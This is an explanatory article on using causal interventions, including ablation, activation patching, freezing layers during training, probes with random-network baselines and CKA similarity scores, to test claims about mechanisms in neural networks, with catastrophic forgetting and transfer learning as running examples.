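# Causal interventions as evidence for mechanisms in neural networks

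## What a claim about a mechanism says and how an intervention tests it

In research on neural networks, an intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a network or of its training while everything else stays as fixed as possible. To learn why a network behaves as it does, researchers switch off a component, undo a stretch of training or stop some of the network from learning, and then observe the effect on its behaviour. They can also measure a network without changing anything, for instance by comparing two copies of it from different stages of training. Such observational comparisons take little effort, and many explanations start from them. Their weakness is that many things inside a network change together, and only some of them matter to any given behaviour.

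### Layers, weights and the other working parts

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own stored numbers, called weights, then adds up the products and sends the results through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. Training sets the weights. It starts with random values, runs small batches of examples through the network, and after each batch moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

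When the network processes an input, each layer produces a pattern of activity, called the layer's representation of the input. The representation changes with the input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training stops.

The last layer is the output head, and all the layers before it make up the body. In a classifier with ten labels, the head has one row of weights for each label. It scores the final representation against each row and predicts the label with the highest score. (In a language model, the rows stand for tokens, the words and word fragments that the model can produce.) The head can separate representations only with flat boundaries, so the body must already have put cats and dogs on different sides. A head is also fitted to a particular body. If further training makes the body swap the positions of cats and dogs, the old head will get both animals wrong, even though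 the representation still separates them perfectly.

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, including the starting weights. Training the same way with a different seed produces a different network and sometimes a very different result. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) made the same change to the training of a 410-million-parameter language model under six seeds. The change reduced the model's forgetting of old material by 4.6% to 46.6%, depending on the seed.

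Researchers can also save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any point in training. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, trained an image classifier on ten tasks in a row and saved a checkpoint after each. They could then compare the final network with the one that had just learned the first task.

### More than a correlation

A mechanism consists of the parts of a network, or the steps of its training, that together produce a behaviour, and of how they produce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the term in much the same way for trained networks. Because a mechanism produces the behaviour, a claim about one goes further than a report of a correlation, such as that activity in layer 12 rises and falls with refusals of harmful requests. The claim that this activity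 makes the model refuse also implies that changing it will change the refusals, which nobody may have observed yet.

A probe, a small model trained to read a property off a representation, can succeed even if the network doesn't use that property. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares a successful probe to someone who throws block letters into a pond and works out the word from the ripples. The ripples carry the information, but the pond does nothing with it. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Elazar and colleagues that a probe's accuracy on a property does not correlate with how much that property matters to the model's task.

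For the philosopher James Woodward and many experimenters, a cause is something whose manipulation would change the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the idea with a barometer. Air pressure drives both the barometer's reading and the weather, so a low reading goes with storms. But turning the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

Not every manipulation will do. A doctor hands out a useless drug, and the patients recover because they expect to. The doctor's act leads both to the swallowing and to the recovery, yet the drug does nothing. Woodward therefore asks for a "surgical" change, one that can reach the effect only by way of the supposed cause. His conditions are that:

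- the intervention alone sets the value of the supposed cause;
- it does not act on the effect by some other route;
- nothing that separately influences the effect also drives the intervention;
- the other causes of the effect keep the values they had.

These conditions are hard to meet inside a network. If a researcher sets a layer's activity to zero, the later layers receive a pattern that no real input ever produced. As in the placebo problem, the network may then fail because of the unfamiliar pattern rather than the loss of whatever information the layer carried.

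A little algebra from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why observation alone cannot settle the matter, however much of it there is. Let X be some feature of the input, Y the activity of a layer and Z the output, with U and V standing for all other influences. One account of the network is

Y = aX + U

Z = bX + cY + V

in which the layer helps to cause the output. Now substitute the first line into the second. The result is Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. Taken as an account of its own, beside the unchanged line for Y, this equation makes the output depend on the input feature and leaves the layer out. The two accounts imply exactly the same correlations among X, Y and Z. They disagree only about what happens when somebody sets Y by hand. On the first account Z moves by c for each unit of Y, and on the second it stays where it is.

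### Pearl's three levels of question

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to a language model that refuses some requests. Here, h is the representation at some layer and y is the model's response.

Patterns of activity in this layer are associated with refusals if P(y | h) differs from P(y). An observer can then predict refusals from the layer, but this does not show that the layer computes them.

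An intervention tests what happens to refusals when a researcher changes the representation h. The notation do(h := value) means that the researcher overwrites h with a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. P(y | h = value) describes the cases where h took that value through its usual causes, while P(y | do(h := value)) describes what happens when the researcher sets the value, cutting h off from those causes. The two can differ greatly. For example, a low barometer reading is evidence that a storm is coming, but setting the barometer low does not make a storm more likely. If refusals change under do(h := value), the researcher can conclude that intervening at this layer changes refusals on the prompts tested. The experiment does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect would hold against a new kind of jailbreak.

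A counterfactual question concerns one past case, such as whether a model that gave a harmful answer to a particular prompt would have refused if h had been different. In medicine, nobody can answer such a question directly, because a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. A researcher can rerun the same prompt on the same weights, but Joshi and colleagues think reruns are not enough, because a counterfactual also requires a model of which underlying factors stay fixed. Their objection seems strong when the claim is about a concept such as harmfulness, whose place in the network is itself a guess, but weaker when the claim is about raw activity. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that the network's own computation can serve as the full causal graph from input to output, and that graph specifies every dependency.

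Evidence at one level does not settle a question at a higher one, as *Position* argues. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) states as a theorem that data from one level almost always leave questions at higher levels open. In practice, researchers often blur these levels. When Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as stronger than the method behind them allowed. That figure is rough because language models did most of the classifying. Researchers also disagree about how much causal rigour the field needs.

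### Necessary and sufficient

A part of a network is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with that part alone. Barez and colleagues pair each property with a test. The test for necessity is to remove the part's activity (an ablation) and see whether the behaviour disappears. The test for sufficiency is to run the network on an input that lacks the relevant information, copy in the part's activity from an input that has it (patching), and see whether the behaviour appears.

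Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. If two components can each do the same job, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, because removing just one changes nothing. The first layer of a simple stack is the opposite case. Every behaviour fails without it because everything passes through it, so its necessity explains almost nothing. An ablation that does no harm may therefore only mean that the network has a backup, and a patch that works does not show whether other routes would have worked too.

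Most results are also a matter of degree. Mueller and colleagues write the size of an effect as

m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where x is the input, z is the component, and m is some measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer. The first term is the ordinary run, in which z takes its natural value z₁. In the second the researcher has replaced that value with z₂. The result depends on the choice of z₂, so "the effect of this component" is incomplete until the replacement is named.

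Han and colleagues define a similar quantity for training. The "causal share" of a group of weights is the fraction of forgetting that disappears when that group is frozen, meaning it is held constant while the other weights continue training. These shares need not add up to 100%, because two groups may each be necessary for the same part of the forgetting, which then counts toward both shares.

### The finished network and its training

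An intervention on a trained network tests what the network depends on now. The researcher may overwrite activity for a single input, do(h := value), or edit the weights, which alters the response to every input. An intervention on training tests how the network came to be that way. Freezing is one example, and holding activity at a set value throughout training is another. This kind of experiment needs a second training run, ideally with the same seed, and the researcher compares two networks with different training histories.

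Intervening during training and intervening on the finished network can give very different results for the same weights. Han and colleagues trained language models on new text, mostly Korean, and measured how much worse the models became on their old material. They traced much of the damage to rows of the output head for tokens that hardly ever appeared in the new text. Freezing this part of the head during training reduced forgetting by between 31% and 51% in five of the six settings they tested. (In the sixth, the smallest model collapsed completely when trained at its usual learning rate.) Yet editing the drifted rows after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. A likely reason is that the other weights had adjusted to the drift during training, so the restored rows no longer matched them. Whatever the reason, the failed repair alone would have been poor evidence that the rows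 played no part in the damage.

### One failure and three explanations

Suppose a network learns task A, naming five animals in photographs, and gets 90% right. It then learns task B, naming the same animals in drawings, with the same output head. Afterwards it gets only 50% of the photographs right, where guessing would give 20%. Three possible explanations follow.

In the *lost representation* explanation, training on drawings has overwritten the body, which now produces much the same activity for photographs of different animals. In the *misaligned head* explanation, the body still produces distinct activity for different photographed animals, but the head no longer maps that activity to the right animal. In the *luck of the seed* explanation, every run loses accuracy on some photographs, but chance determines which ones.

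Three interventions are relevant to the question. The researcher can freeze the body while the network learns B. The researcher can also train the network on B as usual, then freeze the body and replace the old head with a new one trained on A. Finally, the researcher can repeat the whole experiment with, say, twenty seeds and average the predictions of the twenty networks as an ensemble. The table gives the accuracy on photographs that each explanation predicts.

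| Explanation | Body frozen during task B | New head trained on A over the frozen body | Several runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost representation | Stays near 90% | Stays near 50% | Stays near 50% |
| Misaligned head | Falls if the head's own weights moved; stays near 90% if the body shifted under the head | Returns to about 90% | Stays near 50% |
| Luck of the seed | No fixed prediction | No fixed prediction | Rises towards 90% |

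The last column follows from how the networks' errors combine. If luck decides which photographs a run gets wrong, about ten of the twenty networks name any given photograph correctly and the other ten split among four wrong answers, so the right answer usually comes out ahead. If training on drawings damages every run in the same way, the networks make the same mistakes on the same photographs, and averaging preserves them. The test can separate luck from shared damage, but it cannot distinguish a lost representation from a misaligned head.

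Freezing the body is less informative than it looks. If accuracy on photographs survives, that rules out changes in the head's own weights as the cause of the original failure. Theau­se could still be a body that shifted its activity without losing information, while the head stayed the same. If accuracy falls, the head may be the cause, but with the body frozen it had to learn the drawings by itself and may have changed much more than it would have in an ordinary run. The freeze would then have caused the failure it was meant to explain, violating Woodward's condition that other causes keep their values.

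Training a new head is the most direct way to tell a lost representation from a misaligned head. Trivedi and Melwani ran this test on their ten-task classifier. Accuracy on the first task was 0.548 when the network had just learned it and 0.000 after the tenth task. A new head on the frozen body brought it back to 0.415, so the old head accounted for much of the lost accuracy.

It is harder to tell how much of the original representation survived, because a new head also learns. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a probe could identify images of a class 45% of the time in a network retrained without that class, compared with 75% in a network that had only stopped predicting it. Some of the 0.415 may likewise come from general visual features that the body would have learned from the other nine tasks anyway. Trivedi and Melwani's experiments do not include a body that was never trained on the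 first task, so they cannot separate these general features from what remains of the original representation.

Misalignment and loss can both contribute to forgetting. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), realigning a network's representation after it was trained on a new task restored most of its accuracy on the old one. But recovery was incomplete for all but one of the training methods compared, which suggests that some of the representation was also lost.

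### When a test has force

Comparing the body's activity on photographs before and after task B can show that the activity changed, but the comparison alone can't show why. A similarity score of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, is consistent with three explanations. The body may have overwritten the representation, so that the information is lost. It may have rearranged its activity without losing any information, leaving the head misaligned. Or the change may be due to chance, since each run may drift differently and still end up at 0.4.

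This happens in real networks. Trivedi and Melwani compared the main directions of activity at the first checkpoint with those in the final network and found a mean angle of 79°, where 90° would mean they shared no direction. By that measure, almost nothing of the old representation remained. Yet a probe on the final network still reached 76% of the accuracy it had at the checkpoint.

A test can distinguish between rival explanations only if they predict different outcomes. Even a large effect doesn't help if every explanation predicts it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. A magnet tells them apart immediately, but looking at them, weighing them or picking them up never will, however carefully it is done.

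The principle applies to interventions as well as to observations. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on five classes and then on another five, and found that the layers nearest the output had changed most. They suspected that these layers caused the forgetting. The change alone was weak evidence for this, because the same paper describes a training method under which those layers can change by any amount without causing forgetting.

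They froze the lowest layers during training on the second task, which barely affected accuracy on that task. We would expect this if the forgetting came from the highest layers, but equally if it were spread through the whole network and the second task could be learned without changing the lowest layers. They also restored blocks of layers to their weights from the end of the first task. Restoring the highest layers raised accuracy on the first task far more than restoring the same number of the lowest layers, which an even spread of forgetting gives no reason to expect.

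## Observational comparisons: similarity scores, probes and training curves

Ramasesh and colleagues first suspected the highest layers because activity there had changed most between the two tasks. Such observational comparisons usually rely on similarity scores, probes, or training curves.

### Centered kernel alignment

Ramasesh and colleagues measured the change with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. To compute it, a researcher shows the same examples to two networks, or to two checkpoints of one network, and records the activity at a layer of each. Let X be the table of activity from one of them, with a row for each example and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the table from the other. After subtracting each column's average from that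 column, the researcher calculates

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries in a table.

Each entry of YᵀX measures how strongly a neuron in X and a neuron in Y rise and fall together across the examples. The numerator sums the squares of these entries, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. The score is 0 when no neuron in X has any linear relation to any neuron in Y, and 1 when both layers arrange the examples in the same geometry, apart from overall size. Individual neurons need not match for the score to be 1, because rotating the whole arrangement does not change it.

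A similarity score that ignores stretching as well as rotation fails for wide layers, even though the next layer can undo either change equally easily. Kornblith and colleagues proved that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, a score that ignores every reversible linear change can come out the same whatever the layer's activity is. CKA avoids this problem by taking into account how much the activity varies along each direction.

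"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" compares ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier, each trained from different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, it uses several similarity measures to find the most similar layer in another. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and about 15% for the best of the older methods based on canonical correlation.

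### Large directions and small ones

Because CKA depends on size, a few large patterns can settle the score. Any table of activity breaks down into principal components, which are separate patterns of variation across the examples. If X has components uᵢ with variances λᵢ, and Y has components vⱼ with variances μⱼ, then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

where ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩ is 1 for identical components and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose each layer has one component with variance 10 and one with variance 1. If the layers share only the large component, CKA is 100/101, or 0.99. If they share only the small one, it is 1/101, or 0.01.

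Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that the largest components of a representation often aren't the important ones. They trained a small network on 32 binary inputs to produce two outputs. One output copied a single input (the easy feature), and the other reported whether the sum of four other inputs was odd (the hard feature). The network learned both perfectly, and each feature mattered to exactly one output. Yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A plot of the two largest components shows two clusters that differ only in the value of the easy feature, which suggests that the network learned something very simple. A second network that had never learned the hard feature could still get a high CKA with this one.

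The score can also be too low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives the effect of adding strong, irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations. CKA falls to at most the order of √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the original signal and P is the number of examples. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 examples, that is about 0.1, even though the noisy representation still contains the signal.

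It helps to compare several scores. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compares three on English texts and their Italian translations in the language model DeepSeek-V3. All three peak in the middle layers, so the conclusion that the two languages are most alike there doesn't depend on the choice of score. When the analysis concatenates the activity from the last 20 tokens, CKA is also very high in the earliest layers but the other two scores are not, so that early similarity needs another explanation before anyone relies on it.

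### Does similar activity mean similar function?

Two networks can compute exactly the same function with very different representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two layers of weights and no non-linear step, so that the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity from W₁x to QW₁x but leaves the output the same, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x. To show that something similar is possible in non-linear networks, they trained one to recognise handwritten digits and then adjusted its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted labels stayed the same across the whole training set.

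Braun and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why representations in ordinarily trained networks tend to be less arbitrary than they could be. In their linear networks, requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noisy inputs puts almost no constraint on the representation. Requiring robustness to small random changes in the weights, however, forces the similarities between examples into a pattern that the training data fix completely. If training favours networks that are robust in this way, similarity scores will often track function, though this isn't guaranteed in any particular case.

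Yamins and Nayebi (2026) are more optimistic in *Contravariance Theory*. They prove a result about two networks whose activity at two neighbouring layers matches up to a linear map. If the task forces a layer of d units to make real use of at least m non-linear ones, then at least a fraction m/d of the units in one network have an exact counterpart in the other, apart from scale. They also prove that for networks with few spare units and a hard enough task, agreement at the last layer implies agreement at all earlier layers. It is an open question how many real networks come close to these conditions, since most have plenty of spare units. Two networks can also match perfectly in this sense and still have a low CKA score. For example, in a network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000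 leaves the network's function unchanged but makes that neuron dominate the score.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, where function means what an ideal output head could extract from a representation. This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that the same representation can support different functions, because they define function as what the network actually outputs. Two different heads on the same body receive identical representations but may produce different outputs. A claim about a mechanism concerns the head that the network really has, so the theorem gives it little support.

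### Information that the network does not use

A probe tests for one property at a time. To train one, the researcher runs the network on labelled examples, records a layer's activity, and fits a small model, usually a linear one, to predict the labels from that activity. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then scores the probe on examples not used in training. The score is usually accuracy when the labels are categories, and often R², the share of the variation in the labels that the probe explains, when they are numbers.

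A low score does not prove that the information is missing. In Lampinen and colleagues' task, four raw inputs fully determine the hard feature, but a linear regression on those inputs would explain none of it. A more flexible probe would find the feature. More generally, Almudévar and Ortega point out that two representations can look different to a limited observer but identical to a more capable one.

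High scores cause more trouble. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives three digits, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. It has three hidden units, each of which multiplies the digits by its own weights and adds up the results:

- h₁ has weights (1, 1, 0), so h₁ = i + j;
- h₂ has weights (1, 1, 1), so h₂ = i + j + k;
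- h₃ has weights (0, 0, 1), so h₃ = k.

The output weights are (0, 1, 0), so the output equals the second hidden unit, h₂. For the digits 1, 2 and 3, the hidden units have the values 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6.

A probe on h₁ recovers i + j without error, but the output weight on h₁ is zero. The probe's accuracy therefore does not show that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third to the result. If a researcher overwrites h₁ with 9, the value it would have for the digits 4, 5 and 6, the output is still 6.

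Changing the output weights to (1, 0, 1) makes the output h₁ + h₃, or (i + j) + k, so this network does add in two steps. Overwriting h₁ with 9 now gives 12. The two networks have identical hidden activity and outputs on every input, so no probe or similarity score applied to that activity can tell them apart, however much data the researcher collects. Here the difference is visible in the output weights, but a large network has too many routes from a unit to the output for anyone to find such a difference by reading the weights.

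The original network also illustrates a common cause. If the three digits are random and independent, h₁ has a correlation of √(2/3), or about 0.82, with the output. This correlation arises because i and j feed into both h₁ and h₂, but a researcher who knew only the figure might well mistake h₁ for an important part of the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem in their refusal example. Activity at some layer may predict refusals accurately because an earlier layer encodes another concept, perhaps the topic of the request, that affects both.

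### What a network without the mechanism would score

A probe accuracy of 70% or a CKA of 0.5 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two tables of unrelated random numbers, each with n examples and p neurons, have an expected CKA of roughly p/(n + p). This is 0.5 for 1,000 neurons and 1,000 examples, and 0.91 for 1,000 neurons and 100 examples. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* (2024) describes this inflation and uses a debiased version of CKA that removes it.

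Correcting similarity scores for chance can change a conclusion. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation as they grow. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares each similarity score with scores obtained after random shuffling has removed any real relationship. With this correction, the trend towards convergence disappears from measures of overall geometry, but measures of whether examples have the same near neighbours still show significant agreement.

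Probes need baselines partly because a flexible probe can memorise which words go with which labels, even if the network has not organised the words in any useful way. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. A control task gives every word a random label, so that "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and the same kind of probe is trained to predict these labels. Since the labels are random, the probe's accuracy on them reflects its ability to memorise. The probe's selectivity is the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task.

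A control task tests the probe, but some of the structure a probe finds may be unrelated to what the network learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis did not correct for the huge number of comparisons, so it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, looked for similar false positives in neural networks by training probes on BERT, an older language model, and on 100 copies of it with random weights.

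When the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. A random network still produces different activity for different words, so the probe itself can learn which words appear in positive reviews. On parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.

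The third experiment revisited what looked like evidence of an internal map in language models. Earlier work had found that linear probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activity as it processed their names. Méloux and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia-160m, a small open model, but kept only its trained word embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the input, and randomised the layers above them. Probes on the embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did clearly better than the random ones by the end of the network, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

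The right baseline therefore depends on the claim. A fully random network helps to show whether training mattered, and a network with random upper layers shows what the trained upper layers add. Lampinen and colleagues found that a probe could read their easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so finding it after training would be almost no evidence of what the network had learned.

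A language model can also write convincing explanations of features in random networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands. A language model describes each feature from passages where it is active, and the description scores highly if it helps the model pick out other places where the feature is active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained Pythia models, with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and versions of the same models with random weights. The scores fell to nearly chance when Heap and colleagues replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token appeared.

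So a random network preserves enough about individual words to yield features that are easy to describe. But the random models showed no sign of abstraction. Their later-layer features stayed tied to one or a few tokens, whereas those in the trained models responded to a wider range. The scores still have some value, since they separated trained from random networks better in the smallest Pythia model, and an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in one-layer models. But a high score on a large model, reported without the score for its random counterpart, is weak evidence that the features reflect learned computation.

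### Changes that happen together during training

Researchers can also make these comparisons over the course of training, by taking the same two measurements at every checkpoint and plotting them to see whether they change together. In language models, for example, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences form at about the same time as a sudden drop in loss.

Lampinen and colleagues tracked their two features in this way. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but the variance explained by this feature kept growing long afterwards, and grew fastest while the network was getting better at the hard feature. From the curves alone, one might guess that the easy feature's growth helped the network learn the hard feature, that learning the hard feature made the easy one grow, or that some third change caused both.

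Almost everything in a network changes during training, so two curves rising together is weak evidence of a link between them. Repeating the run with several seeds makes the comparison stronger. If both changes come at step 2,000 under one seed and at step 5,000 under another, the number of training steps can't fully explain why they coincide, though something else within each run may still drive them both. If both changes fall between the same two consecutive checkpoints, the curves can't show which came first.

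The curves also didn't show why the easy feature took up so much of the representation. It was simpler, but the network had also learned it first. To separate these explanations, Lampinen and colleagues had the network master the hard feature before it started on the easy one. The gap between the features narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more of the representation, so training order was only part of the explanation. Another part seems to be that a network can encode a hard feature in many ways. The gap closed when they trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern among its four inputs, not just the final odd-or-even answer.

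### What observation does well

A researcher can record the activity of every layer in a network by running a set of examples through it once, and can then compare the layers. Testing components by intervention usually takes at least one more run per component, and intervening on training takes a new training run. Observation is therefore a sensible way to decide where to intervene. For instance, probes at successive layers can show the depth at which each example's prediction settles, and researchers have linked this depth to memorisation.

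Comparing representations takes little compute and can be useful, as Kornblith and colleagues showed with an image classifier that they made deeper by repeating its layers. Doubling the depth improved its accuracy, but greater depths made it worse. At eight times the original depth, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's, as measured by CKA, which suggested that the later layers were doing little. Probes trained on each layer supported this, since their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The obvious next experiment would be to remove the later layers.

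Observation can also refute a claim. If a probe recovers a property from new examples and does better than its controls, the network has not lost all information about that property. Pythia's upper layers cannot be building the whole map of the world from scratch, because its embeddings already contain part of it. And if a behaviour appears several checkpoints before its supposed cause, that cause cannot have produced it.

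An observational comparison describes the network as it normally runs, without the unusual activity that an ablation can create. To choose a more realistic replacement for a layer's activity, the researcher first has to observe the layer's normal activity.

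## Freezing layers during training

Comparing checkpoints can show that a layer changed during training. To find out whether the change mattered, a researcher can prevent it and train the network again. After each batch, gradient descent moves the weights θₗ of layer l by a small step:

θₗ ← θₗ − αₗ · ∂L/∂θₗ

Here L is the error on the batch and αₗ is the layer's learning rate, usually the same for every layer. Freezing sets αₗ to zero for the chosen layers. Frozen layers still process every input and pass the error signal to the layers below, so they still affect what the rest of the network learns.

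### Choices in a freezing experiment

The researcher chooses which layers to freeze, for which part of training, and at what values. Freezing a layer at trained values tests whether its existing features are good enough for the training that follows, while freezing it at random values tests whether it needs to learn at all. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tried random values in an eight-layer image classifier. Accuracy fell quickly when they froze the first one or two layers, and dropped almost to chance with three or more. However, the network with three random layers never converged, so better training settings might have improved its accuracy.

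Parts of a layer can change even when its learning rate is zero. Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Yosinski and colleagues switched it off for frozen weights. Batch normalisation causes more trouble because it rescales a layer's activity using running averages of the activity's mean and variance, which keep updating unless the researcher fixes them too.

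The averages can greatly affect performance. Kalb and Beyerer (2023), in *Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions*, trained a network to label every pixel of street scenes, first in clear weather and then in rain. They scored it from 0 to 100 by how well its predicted regions overlapped the true ones. Training on rain cut the clear-weather score from 72.0 to 38.8. They then recalculated the averages on a mixture of old and new images, without changing any weights, and the score rose to 58.2.

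### Necessary changes and sufficient changes

Freezing one layer while the others train tests whether that layer's change is necessary for a behaviour. Training only that layer tests whether its change is sufficient. If the behaviour still appears when the layer is frozen, the change is not necessary, but it may have contributed to the behaviour in the ordinary run, when all the layers were trained.

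In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a sufficiency test on individual weights. They found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, typically changed only 5% to 30% of a language model's weights. They then retrained the original model on the same data, updating only those weights and freezing the rest. In one experiment, the resulting model solved 72.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the fully trained model, and the two had almost identical weights.

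In the fully trained model, about 72% of the weights never changed, and another 8% received updates that cancelled out. Freezing these weights therefore prevented only the temporary changes in that 8%, and the experiment shows that the model didn't need those changes. It doesn't show that anyone could have identified the important weights in advance, because the list of them came from a completed training run.

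### Specific features and layers that depend on each other

In their main experiment, Yosinski and colleagues froze layers to find where an image network's features stop being general and become specific to one task. They split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at random into two sets of 500, A and B, and trained a network on each. They then copied the first n layers of the A network into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from scratch on B. If this network did as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied features were general enough for both tasks.

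If the network with frozen layers copied from A did worse on B, the copied features might be too specific to A. Alternatively, neighbouring layers might have adapted to each other during the original training in a way that fresh upper layers could not relearn while the lower ones stayed fixed. To tell these explanations apart, Yosinski and colleagues also copied and froze the first n layers of the B network and trained fresh upper layers on B again. This is a matched control, a second intervention of the same kind and size that leaves out only the thing under test, here the change of task. Any loss in the control must come from separating layers that had adapted to each other.

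Freezing the first one or two layers didn't reduce the control's accuracy. Its accuracy fell when the split was in the middle of the network, especially after layer 4 or 5, but had nearly recovered by layer 6. The layers copied from A transferred almost perfectly up to layer 2, with a slight loss at layer 3 and larger losses from layer 4 onwards. Comparing the two shows that broken co-adaptation caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, and overly specific features caused most of it at layers 6 and 7. Without the control, the loss from broken co-adaptation would also have looked like an effect of overly specific features.

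Yosinski and colleagues repeated both versions with the copied layers free to learn. The control's drop in performance disappeared. The networks that started with layers from A now did better than a network trained only on B, by 1.6% on average. They also beat the unfrozen control by 1.4%. That control had trained for as long as they had, so the extra training time can't explain the benefit.

A feature's generality depends on the two tasks. When one set contained man-made objects and the other natural ones, freezing all seven copied layers reduced performance by about 25%, compared with 8% for the random split. *Rethinking Two Consensuses of the Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) concludes that even the first few layers may be less transferable than researchers had thought.

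### Lower layers settle first

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) suggested that the lower layers of a network finish learning earlier than the higher ones. It compared each layer during training with the same layer at the end of training. The method discards directions in which a layer's activity hardly varies, finds the combinations of neurons that correlate best between the two versions, and averages those correlations. In two image classifiers, the layers nearest the input settled into their final representations first, although the very top layers did not fit the pattern.

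They tested this with a schedule that freezes layer i of an L-layer network after a fraction i/L of training. In a ten-layer network trained for 100 passes through the data, the first layer would stop learning after 10 passes and the fifth after 50. The schedule saved computation, and networks trained with it classified new images better than those trained in the usual way.

If the lower layers had still needed essential changes when they were frozen, accuracy should have fallen, but it didn't. This result is useful because it doesn't depend on measures based on canonical correlation, which Kornblith and colleagues later found often fail to match even corresponding layers of two networks. However, the upper layers kept training and may have compensated for changes the lower layers still needed. Freezing from the top down, on an equally long schedule, would help show whether the order matters.

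### Does meta-learning relearn features or reuse them?

Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. In a popular method called MAML, an outer loop searches for good starting weights, and an inner loop adapts a copy of those weights to each task with a few steps of gradient descent. This might work because the inner loop rapidly rebuilds the network's features for each task, or because the starting weights already provide features that every task can reuse.

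In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu et al. (2019) trained an image classifier with MAML, then froze its body while it adapted to new tasks, each with five unfamiliar classes. The head still had to adapt because its five outputs stood for different classes in each task. With one labelled image per class, accuracy was 46.3% with the body frozen and 46.9% without freezing. With five, it was 61.0% and 63.1%. When nothing was frozen, adaptation also changed the body's activity less than the head's, with before-and-after similarity scores above 0.9 for the body and below 0.5 for the head.

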